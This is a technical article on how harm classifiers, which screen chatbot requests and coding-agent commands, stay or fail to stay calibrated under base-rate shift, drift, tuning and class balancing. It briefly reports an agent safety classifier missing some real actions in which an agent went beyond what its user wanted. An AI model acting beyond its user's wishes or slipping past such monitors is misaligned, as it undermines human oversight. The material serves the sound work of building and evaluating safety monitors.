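# Calibration of harm classifiers inside and outside their training distribution, and when thresholds on predicted harm keep their meaning

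## What a predicted probability of harm means and what a threshold does with it

A harm classifier is a trained model that gives an input, or an action proposed by an AI system, a score between 0 and 1. The score is meant to be the probability that the input or action will cause harm. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen requests and replies, and companies that sell AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by running commands or browsing the web) use them to screen commands before they run. If a score is above a set threshold, the surrounding system blocks the input or action, asks a person to review it, or sends it to a slower and more thorough model. Otherwise, the system lets it through.

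A threshold has a definite meaning only if the scores do. An operator might block requests that score 0.5 or higher because they seem more likely to be harmful than not. That reasoning holds if about half of the requests scoring 0.5 are harmful, but fails if only one in twenty is. Calibration is the match between scores and how often requests with those scores are harmful. It differs from the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a classifier can lose it without being changed.

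### Scores, thresholds and error rates

OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes a model that takes a text or an image and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. For a frame from a war film, the model gives 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.001 for harassment, and flags the image only for violence. Developers can use these flags or apply their own thresholds to the scores, for instance to choose what to send for human review.

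A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. In older documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI told developers not to interpret its moderation scores as probabilities. It changed its position with a new model, whose scores it says more accurately represent the probability that a piece of content violates the relevant policy (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024).

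A probability of harm also does not measure how bad the harm would be. The filters described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* compute separate scores for probability and severity, and each score is assigned one of four levels from negligible to high. The customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. In the sample outputs, a probability score of 0.72 is rated medium and 0.95 is rated high. Google's *Safety settings* describes an interface that blocks on probability alone, and compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence may be more likely to be classified as unsafe, though many readers would find the second more severe.

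The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a classifier that screens a coding agent's commands and answers yes or no instead of giving a probability. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, a true-positive rate of 83%. It caught about 94% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, so the true-positive rate depends on which harmful cases the tester collects.

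These results do not show how often a blocked command was dangerous. If one command in 100 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands the classifier blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks are correct. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, it blocks about 8 dangerous commands and the same 40 harmless ones, so about one-sixth of its blocks are correct. Anthropic collected the 52 dangerous actions separately from the traffic sample, so its results do not establish the base rate of dangerous commands. The stakes are higher now that the classifier has replaced routine human approval, a change announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test before the change, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid human testers caught 13.6%.

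Crossing a threshold often has milder consequences than a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used a first-stage classifier that needed little compute and escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger one. The whole system's refusal rate was 0.05%. A threshold can also be set below a 50% probability of harm. When a biology request to Anthropic's model Fable 5 triggers a classifier, Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the boundary includes a safety margin, so requests that are very likely benign also trigger the classifier. The company accepts those false alarms because a single missed case could be catastrophic.

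### Three classifiers on the same requests

The usual formal definition of calibration is the one that Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give for classifiers with two outcomes. In the case of harm it reads

P(harmful | score = *s*) = *s*, for every score *s*.

If a classifier is calibrated, 30% of the cases it scores 0.3 turn out to be harmful. Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

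Suppose three classifiers score the same 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Classifier A gives every request a score of 0.01. Classifier B gives a score of 0.4 to 200 requests, of which 80 are harmful, and 0.002 to the other 9,800, of which 20 are harmful. Classifier C sorts the requests into the same two groups as B but gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.0001.

| Classifier | Scores | Share really harmful | Harmful requests implied by the scores | AUROC | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
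|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 for all | 1% | 100 | 0.50 | none |
| B | 0.4 for 200; 0.002 for 9,800 | 40%; 0.2% | about 100 | 0.89 | none |
| C | 0.9 for 200; 0.0001 for 9,800 | 40%; 0.2% | about 181 | 0.89 | 200, of which 80 harmful |

Classifier A gives every request a score of 1%, and it is calibrated because 1% of those requests are harmful. But it cannot be used for screening, because every threshold flags either all the requests or none. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich calls such a classifier "perfectly calibrated but useless" in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*.

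B also flags nothing at 0.5, but for a better reason, which is that no group of requests it can pick out is more likely harmful than not. An operator who blocks only above even odds has in effect decided to let these requests through. An operator who thinks a 40% chance of harm justifies human review can set the threshold anywhere between 0.002 and 0.4. The system then flags 200 requests and catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% (120 of the 9,900 harmless requests).

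C at 0.5 flags those same 200 requests and catches 80 harmful ones, where A and B catch none, but it doesn't do what the operator asked for. Its score of 0.9 implies that one in ten of the blocked requests is harmless, when in fact six in ten are. Its low scores are too low, since they imply one harmful request among the 9,800 that pass, and there are 20. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine language models that companies and researchers had built as harm classifiers, on twelve benchmarks, and found that they tend to be overconfident like C, with scores more extreme than the actual frequencies of harm.

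A single error figure can hide the difference because it combines two kinds of error. Dietterich splits the average squared gap between score and outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is zero when scores match frequencies, and the refinement part shrinks as the share of harmful cases at each score approaches 0 or 1. Classifier A has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.0099, while B has 0 and 0.0068. C has 0.0050 and 0.0068, a total of 0.0118. C therefore has a larger total error than A, although C can find most of the harmful requests and A cannot find any.

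With plenty of labelled requests, an operator can do exactly as well with C as with B, despite C's false numbers. They can try every threshold on the labelled data and find that any value between 0.0001 and 0.9 gives the same 200 flags. The blog post *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues more generally that replacing the scores with any others that keep the same order leaves the same decisions available, so discrimination limits how good the decisions can be. Calibration lets an operator predict the results without labels. Using B's scores alone, they can compute that a threshold of 0.3 will flag 200 requests, catch about 80 harmful ones and miss about 20. The same computation with C wrongly gives 180 caught and 1 missed. Since labels for harm are expensive and often arrive late, operators often rely on such estimates without checking them.

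Published figures often don't show whether a classifier's scores are calibrated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a model whose scores the company had called calibrated. It lists a discrimination measure for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no calibration figure. This omission predates AI moderation. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of discrimination and 36% with a measure of calibration.

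### When harm becomes ten times rarer

Now let harm become ten times rarer and leave everything else alone. The 100 harmful requests arrive in a stream of 100,000 instead of 10,000. Harmful requests look as they did before, so B still gives 0.4 to 80 of them. Harmless requests look as they did before too, so B still gives 0.4 to 1.2% of them, which now makes 1,211 requests. Of the 1,291 requests that score 0.4, the harmful share is

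80 / (80 + 1,211) ≈ 6%.

The requests at the lower score are now harmful about 0.02% of the time, a tenth of the predicted rate. The classifier hasn't changed, and it still has a true-positive rate of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1.2% and an AUROC of 0.89. However, only about one in sixteen flagged requests is now harmful, down from two in five. Classifier A was calibrated by construction on the old stream, but it overstates the risk on the new one.

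So "B is calibrated" is an incomplete statement, because calibration depends on the distribution of cases as well as the classifier. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, concludes that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated from one distribution to another. The change from test set to live traffic is often much larger than the one above. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, then deploys it on traffic where 1% are. If nothing else differs, the requests that score 0.9 are harmful about 8% of the time.

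### Three kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time in which cases a classifier receives or which of them are harmful. Its three main kinds differ in their effect on the ranking.

The change in B's base rate is what the technical literature calls prior probability shift or label shift. The mix of harmful and harmless cases changes, but harmful cases still look like harmful cases and harmless ones like harmless ones. The true- and false-positive rates measured earlier therefore still hold, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes, and the ranking is intact. All the probabilities are off in the same direction, and someone who knows the new base rate can correct them by multiplying every score's odds by the same factor. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts antibiotic resistance in hospital patients, offers this correction as an option. A hospital enters its local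 rate of resistance, and the software adjusts each prediction. In the experiments on image classifiers in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), recalibrating with the new base rate kept miscalibration close to zero across all the imbalances tested, and the AUROC needed no correction.

A change in the inputs, or covariate shift, alters which requests arrive, while each request stays exactly as likely to be harmful as before. This would not affect the calibration of a classifier whose score equalled the true probability for every request, but actual classifiers are right only on average. Suppose that the 200 requests to which B gives 0.4 consist of 100 in English, 20 of them harmful, and 100 in other languages, 60 of them harmful. The average is 40%, so B is calibrated at that score. If the requests in other languages then triple, 200 of the 400 requests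 at that score are harmful, and a score of 0.4 now corresponds to a 50% chance of harm. The scores and the correct order of any two requests have not changed, but the share of pairs that the classifier ranks correctly can rise or fall, depending on whether the new mix has a larger share of requests that it handles well. *Shift Happens* (2021) makes the general point that a classifier can underperform after a covariate shift unless it was optimal to begin with.

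The third change, concept shift, is a change in the relation between input and harm. After it, the scores may no longer rank inputs correctly by risk. For example, a command that installs a popular software package is harmless until an attacker takes over the package. The command's text and score stay the same, but it may now be riskier than commands with much higher scores. Raising or lowering all scores together cannot correct the ranking, so the operator needs new labels and usually a retrained classifier.

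These types are idealised, as the sources that rely on them acknowledge. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model for lung-cancer patients at a site where the outcome was rarer than in the model's original data. It applied a base-rate correction but did not assume that only the base rate had changed. The same caution applies to harm classifiers, because if a crackdown drives away nine in ten attackers, those who remain are probably not a random sample of the original group.

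### Groups of cases and single cases

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. The oldest examples come from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 in which it rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%. None of those days alone could have shown whether the forecaster was well calibrated.

Some definitions are stricter. Dietterich first requires the score to equal the true probability for each individual input, then observes that nobody can measure this without many identical copies of the input. Testers therefore have to pool cases, usually those with similar scores, which is how classifier A passes. Because of this pooling, a calibrated score of 0.4 guarantees nothing about an individual request. In the example with two languages, an operator who looks only at scores sees 200 requests with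 a 40% chance of harm, while one who also looks at the language sees 100 requests at 20% and 100 at 60%, and with a threshold of 0.5 would want to block the second group.

Looking at more features does not settle the matter, because every request belongs to indefinitely many groups, such as requests in French, requests sent at night, or requests that mention a chemical. Harm is more frequent in some groups than in others, and choosing which group to use is known as the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the problem to risk scores for people. A common defence of calibration within groups such as race or sex is that a given score then "means the same thing" for everybody. Hu replies that this privileges one grouping without argument, and that no imperfect classifier can be calibrated in every group. This is because the cases a classifier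 gets wrong also form a group. For example, the 20 harmful requests that classifier B scored at 0.002 form a group in which the frequency of harm is 100%.

Hu's argument is about fairness, but it also applies to requests and commands. It justifies a threshold as a policy for many cases, which is a narrower claim than the phrase "this request has a 40% chance of being harmful" suggests. If an operator flags everything scored 0.4 or above, a roughly predictable share of the flags will be correct over a long run of cases like those used to check calibration. If the operator can name a large group in advance, such as requests in one language, the scores can also be checked within that group, and they should be if the policy covers it.

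### Two uses of the word "calibration"

Papers on harm classifiers also describe calibrating a threshold, which is different from calibrating probabilities. The developer scores a sample of harmless cases and sets the threshold at the level that only, say, 1% of them exceed. This fitted threshold is a quantile of the sample scores, chosen to give a particular false-positive rate. The scores do not have to be probabilities, so C works as well as B.

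*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Its method wraps an existing classifier, such as one for phishing emails, and controls how often legitimate inputs trigger an intervention. In a test where 2% of emails were phishing, it removed 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails, with a confidence interval from 10 to 43. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, roughly that new legitimate cases come from the same source as the sample, and it doesn't cover how many harmful cases the threshold catches. Some of the language models tested gave only 10 or 11 distinct scores, which limits the choice of threshold. Classifier B is an extreme case. It gives only two distinct scores, so the only possible false-positive rates are 0, 1.2% and 100%.

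The same document or company can use "calibrate" in both senses. Li and colleagues first calibrate their model's probabilities, then calibrate the thresholds on separate patients. In 2024, OpenAI used "calibrated" to describe scores that represent probabilities, but in its developer guide it uses "recalibration" to mean setting new thresholds, warning that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time" as it upgrades the model.

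The two properties also fail under different conditions. If harmful requests become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, a threshold fitted to B's scores keeps its false-positive rate of 1.2%, because that rate depends only on harmless requests. But the probabilities are no longer calibrated, and the share of flagged requests that are harmful falls from 40% to 6%.

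## Training a classifier so that its probabilities match outcomes on familiar data

Developers seldom train a harm classifier specifically for calibration. They collect labelled cases, choose a loss (a penalty computed from the classifier's score *s* and the true label), and adjust the classifier until the average loss stops falling. Whether the scores are calibrated depends largely on the loss. A loss is proper if, among cases that are harmful with probability *q*, its expected value is lowest when the score is *q*. Two common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are proper. Squared error is (1 − *s*)² for a harmful case and *s*² for a harmless one. Cross-entropy is −ln *s* for a harmful case and −ln(1 − *s*) for a harmless one.

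### Why a low loss tends to bring calibration

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.7 to a group of requests of which 60% are harmful. Their average squared error is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25. With a score of 0.6 it would be 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Cross-entropy falls as well, from 0.696 to 0.673. For squared error the general expression is

(*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

where the two terms are the calibration and refinement parts of the error from the previous section. Only the first depends on the score.

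This correction depends only on the score, changing every output of 0.7 to 0.6, so it requires no better understanding of the requests. A large neural network can easily represent such an adjustment, so training that has brought the loss close to its minimum should already have made it.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about strictly proper losses. A loss is strictly proper if predicting the true probability is the only way to minimize its expected value. For such a loss, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function, which maps each score to a new score, lowers its expected loss.

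The proof considers each score separately. Suppose first that the classifier is calibrated, and take the cases with score *s*. A fraction *s* of them are harmful, so no other score would give them a lower expected loss. Since κ only replaces *s* with another score, it cannot lower the expected loss at any *s*, and so cannot lower the average over all cases. Now suppose the classifier is not calibrated, and let κ(*s*) be the actual frequency of harm among the cases with score *s*. Replacing *s* with κ(*s*) never raises the expected loss, and strictly lowers it wherever the two differ. Because the classifier is not calibrated, they differ for a positive share of the cases, so the overall loss falls.

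A classifier can meet this condition and still be far from the lowest possible loss. Classifier A from the previous section, which gave every request a score of 0.01, meets it. Changing Classifier C's scores of 0.9 to 0.4 and its scores of 0.0001 to 0.002 cuts its squared error from 0.0118 to 0.0068, so Classifier C doesn't meet the condition.

### A version for classifiers that are nearly calibrated

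Real classifiers are at best nearly calibrated, and networks cannot represent some adjustments κ, such as one that changes a score of 0.7 but not 0.7001. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual adjustments. A function η is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. They define two quantities, where *f*(*x*) is the score of case *x* and E is the average over the distribution.

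- The smooth calibration error, smCE, is the largest value of E[(*y* − *f*(*x*)) · η(*f*(*x*))] that any 1-Lipschitz η with values between −1 and 1 can produce.
- The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in expected squared error available from replacing *f*(*x*) with *f*(*x*) + η(*f*(*x*)), where η is 1-Lipschitz and the new scores stay between 0 and 1.

In the first definition η works as a set of weights on the errors. If scores near 0.9 are too high, *y* − *f*(*x*) is negative there on average, and a weight of −1 turns it into a positive contribution. Because η has to change gradually, opposite errors at 0.500 and 0.501 nearly cancel, whereas a consistent error over a range of scores counts in full. The theorem is that for every classifier and every distribution

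smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 · smCE.

Both inequalities follow from expanding a square. Adding η to the scores changes the expected squared error by −2E[(*y* − *f*)η] + E[η²]. The first term can lower the error by at most 2 · smCE and the second can't lower it, which gives the right-hand inequality. For the left-hand one, let β be the smooth calibration error and let η be the function that attains it. Adding βη to the scores lowers the squared error by at least 2β² − β² = β².

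Classifier C has a smooth calibration error of 0.0098, and its post-processing gap of 0.0050 is within the theorem's limits of about 0.0001 and 0.0196. Both values are small even though one score is badly wrong, because only 200 of the 10,000 requests have that score. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, where the adjustment applies to the logit, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is the number a network computes just before converting it to a probability.

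A small gap therefore guarantees a small calibration error. Training provably limits the gap if the developer minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and if gradual post-processing keeps the model within the allowed class and adds at most one unit of complexity. If such post-processing could lower the squared error by more than λ, the processed model would have a lower total, so training would have produced that model instead. The gap is then at most λ and the smooth calibration error at most √λ. For neural networks trained in the ordinary way, Błasiok and colleagues offer only a heuristic argument that a few extra layers could do the post-processing, so a well-trained network should have no such gain left.

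### When the model cannot represent the correction

The argument fails for models that cannot make the adjustment, and Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression. Half of the cases are negative and half are positive. A single feature *x* is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the negative cases and between −1 and 3 for the positive ones. If positive means harmful, every case with *x* below −1 is harmless, every case with *x* above 1 is harmful, and any case in between has exactly a one-half chance of being harmful.

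Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to this staircase. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives a score of about 0.81 at *x* = 1 and about 0.19 at *x* = −1. A case that scores 0.8 therefore has a 50% chance of being harmful, while one that scores 0.82 is certain to be. Logistic regression could instead give every case a score of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the miscalibrated curve has lower cross-entropy. A post-processing function with two steps would lower the cross-entropy further, but logistic regression cannot represent one.

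The example contradicts the common belief that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default. Błasiok and colleagues quote this claim from the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. This matters for harm classifiers because one way to build them with little compute is to fit a logistic regression to features taken from a larger model. Such a classifier may rank requests well, but minimizing its training loss does not guarantee that its probabilities are calibrated.

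### From the training data to new data of the same kind

The theorem concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution, but developers can only minimise the average loss on the cases they have collected. A network can be calibrated on those cases but miscalibrated on new ones from the same source. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Many papers apply this measure to the model's confidence in its chosen answer, so a harm score of 0.2 counts as 80% confidence in "harmless".

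Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the error on new data into two parts:

test calibration error ≤ training calibration error + |test calibration error − training calibration error|.

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. Carrell and colleagues make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that calibration error on the training data is close to zero almost regardless of the network's design, even early in training when the network still makes many mistakes. The second is that the calibration generalization gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between the error rates on test and training data. If both claims hold, a network that classifies new cases about as accurately as its training cases will be well calibrated on the new cases. They don't consider either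 claim universal.

In the main experiment, a small image network learned to tell cars from trucks by training repeatedly on the same 10,000 synthetic images. Early on, its test error rate was above 20%, but its calibration errors on training and test images were both below 5%. As the network came to fit the training images almost perfectly, most of its confidences rose above 90%. Its calibration error fell to nearly zero on the training images but rose close to the test error rate on test images. When the network received fresh images throughout training, its test calibration error stayed at or below about 5%.

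Late in training, a classifier that has memorised its training labels gives scores near 0 or 1 and is right on every training case. If its scores are just as extreme on new cases but it is wrong on 8% of them, its calibration error is about 8%. Cross-entropy encourages these extreme scores because, once every training case is on the right side of 0.5, making the scores more extreme is the only way to reduce the loss further.

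Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, show that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most its value on the training data plus a generalization gap. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends Błasiok and colleagues' result to finite samples, for training that penalises large parameters.

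All these bounds concern averages over every case, and harm is rare. Classifier C has an expected calibration error of only 1.2% on its 10,000 requests, yet just 40% of the requests it scores at 0.9 are harmful.

### Why studies of image networks disagreed

The calibration generalization gap helps explain two older findings that seem to conflict. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image classifiers of the time were strongly overconfident, although much smaller networks from a decade or two earlier had been well calibrated. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and improved with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. During part of one long training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images got worse. Developers of such networks wanted the lower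 error rate, so they kept training and got worse probabilities, perhaps without noticing.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 models and found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. Carrell and colleagues, like Błasiok and colleagues, attribute the change to the newer networks' far larger training sets. With that much data, training loss and test loss are almost the same, whereas the older networks memorised their small training sets.

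Minderer and colleagues instead suspected the architecture, because their best-calibrated model families did not use convolutions, the standard building block of earlier image networks. They also had evidence against the importance of data. When they enlarged one family's initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images, calibration showed no consistent change. After a simple recalibration, one model's calibration error was 1.85% with both the smallest and the largest set.

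That experiment does not settle the matter. All the versions had a final round of training on the same 1.3 million images, and Carrell and colleagues' theory is about the gap between training and test error at the end of that round. Recalibration also removes the general overconfidence that memorising produces. The gap is still the better-supported explanation for the overconfidence seen in 2017, but architecture may also have contributed.

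Neither result describes current image models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newest ones are underconfident on familiar data, whereas memorisation would make them overconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older and less accurate vision transformer had a calibration error of 3.8%. One possible cause is the heavier regularisation in newer training recipes, though Hekler and colleagues did not isolate a cause. Some forms of regularisation change the training target. In label smoothing, the developer replaces the labels 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05, so the lowest loss for a certain case comes at a score of 0.95. On four medical image datasets, some with fewer than a thousand images, convolutional networks were the better-calibrated models, regardless of generation.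 A developer can't infer a harm classifier's calibration from its date or design and has to measure it.

When choosing where to stop training, a developer who keeps the version of the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out cases will usually get better probabilities than one who keeps the version with the fewest errors.

### Base language models and tuned ones

Most current harm classifiers are language models, which are trained differently. Their developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have only learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), with cross-entropy as the loss. All of them were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the researchers attribute this to that way of training.

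Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models are calibrated over the meanings of whole answers, which is less obvious from the theorem than calibration on the next token. They asked a model each question 50 times, with five worked examples in the prompt, and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the correct answer. A calibrated model would be right on 70% of the questions where its largest group holds 70% of the answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations, using two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions, and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first.

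Nakkiran and colleagues' theory adapts the post-processing argument. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, making all answers in the largest group somewhat less likely would lower its loss. But a language model produces one token at a time, so to make that change it has to adjust its first token according to the overall distribution of its answers to the question. They therefore predicted that a model would be calibrated where it can easily learn to predict that distribution before it starts writing. They support some steps of the full argument with experiments but have not proved them.

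The results matched the predictions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and the small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones. Many models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to turn a base model into a chat assistant, were miscalibrated and typically overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than the third. The third version had also been tuned with direct preference optimisation, a method related to reinforcement learning that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

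Chain-of-thought broke calibration on the mathematics problems even in base models, though it made those models underconfident. Different chains of reasoning reached different answers, and the most common answer was almost always right even though well under 100% of the chains reached it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. The average calibration error was about 6% for the base versions and 19% for the tuned ones, and it reached 22% when the questions came in the chat format people normally use. Accuracy also rose with tuning, and again with the chat format.

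Suppose reinforcement learning gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and that 60% of a certain kind of request is harmful. If the model answers "harmful" with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1, so the training pushes the model towards certainty, whereas cross-entropy training would have kept *p* at 0.6. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers optimise for accuracy and measure nothing else.

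### A chat model as a harm judge

Many operators skip training and ask a chat model whether a request is harmful. They use either the probability the model assigns to the word "harmful" or a number it writes in its answer. The proper-loss argument gives no reason to expect either score to be calibrated, because nobody has trained the model with that prompt to minimise a loss on examples labelled for harm. The model has also usually gone through reinforcement learning, and it may reason before answering.

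*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open chat models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. The calibration errors of their token probabilities ranged from 12.6% to 36.8%. The worst-calibrated model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items. For every model, confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the token probability, and Llama's error fell to 18.9%. Stated confidence isn't always better calibrated, though. On the multiple-choice questions of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuned models' stated percentages were much further from the truth than their token probabilities.

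A model's stated confidence also depends on how the operator asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. An operator who asks a judge for a verdict and then for its confidence might therefore get a better estimate by presenting the verdict as somebody else's. None of these studies tested this on judgements of harm.

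Cross-entropy training on labelled cases addresses the problem more directly. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training three chat models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples from a moderation dataset published by OpenAI. One uses cross-entropy on the verdict, and the other uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and lets the model reason first. The paper tests the trained models on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe prompts that look dangerous.

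| Training | Accuracy, same dataset | Calibration error, same dataset | Calibration error, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 74–82% | 16–24% | 15–23% |
| Cross-entropy | 84–88% | 4–5% | 7–12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88–89% | 11–12% | 12–20% |

Reinforcement learning gave slightly better verdicts but much worse probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the worse probabilities to the reasoning the model writes before its verdict. That reasoning already settles the verdict, so the probability of the final word is close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Their modified form of reinforcement learning, which acts directly on the verdict's probability, reduced calibration error by up to 9 points at similar accuracy.

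Training a classifier on harm with cross-entropy does not make it calibrated everywhere. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that even the best classifiers trained specifically to detect harm had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Some of that error may arise because the classifiers and benchmarks did not all define harm the same way. In Yibo Hu's comparison, such classifiers were still better calibrated than chat models, with an average error of 13% against 20.5% on benchmarks that had no known overlap with the classifiers' training data.

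A base model with a few examples in its prompt may still be miscalibrated for an operator's harm policy, even though it avoids the damage from tuning. Its calibration is relative to the kind of text it was trained on, and the policy may differ from what that text implies. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on questions about popular misconceptions for a similar reason.

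### Weighted losses and balanced classes

Harmful cases are rare, so developers often give them extra weight in training. This changes what the scores mean. If each harmful case counts *w* times, the expected cross-entropy for cases that are harmful with probability *q* is

−*wq* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *s*/(1 − *s*) = *w* · *q*/(1 − *q*). When the weighted loss is lowest, the classifier's predicted odds are therefore *w* times the true odds, where odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. With a weight of 10, requests that are harmful 5% of the time get a score of about 0.34. Repeating harmful examples or discarding harmless ones until the two classes are equal in size has the same effect. If 1% of the original cases were harmful, balancing multiplies the odds by 99.

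Developers have good reasons to balance harmful and harmless items. Yibo Hu used equal numbers of each so that a model couldn't look good by flagging everything. With balanced data, the model's scores need a correction before anyone reads them as probabilities on live traffic.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the base rate in the balanced data and π′ the base rate in the traffic. Among cases with score *s* in the balanced data,

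odds of harm = π/(1 − π) × P(*s* | harmful)/P(*s* | harmless).

If harmful cases look the same in both places, and harmless cases do too, the second factor is the same in both. Only the first one changes, so

odds in the traffic = odds in the balanced data × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

If the classifier is calibrated on balanced data, where half the cases are harmful, a score of *s* means the odds of harm are *s*/(1 − *s*). A score of 0.9 therefore means odds of 9. Where one case in a thousand is harmful, the overall odds of harm are 1/999 instead of 1, so the corrected odds for that score are 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009. This is a probability of about 0.9%.

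| Score on data where half the cases are harmful | Probability of harm if 1 in 100 is harmful | Probability of harm if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

An operator who wants to block requests that are more likely harmful than not would need a threshold of 0.999 in the second setting. Small errors in the score matter greatly near 1, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds by about ten. Benchmarks are too small to check whether scores are accurate in this range. Yibo Hu's benchmark has about 700 harmless items, so if one harmless case in a thousand scores above a threshold, on average fewer than one of those items would.

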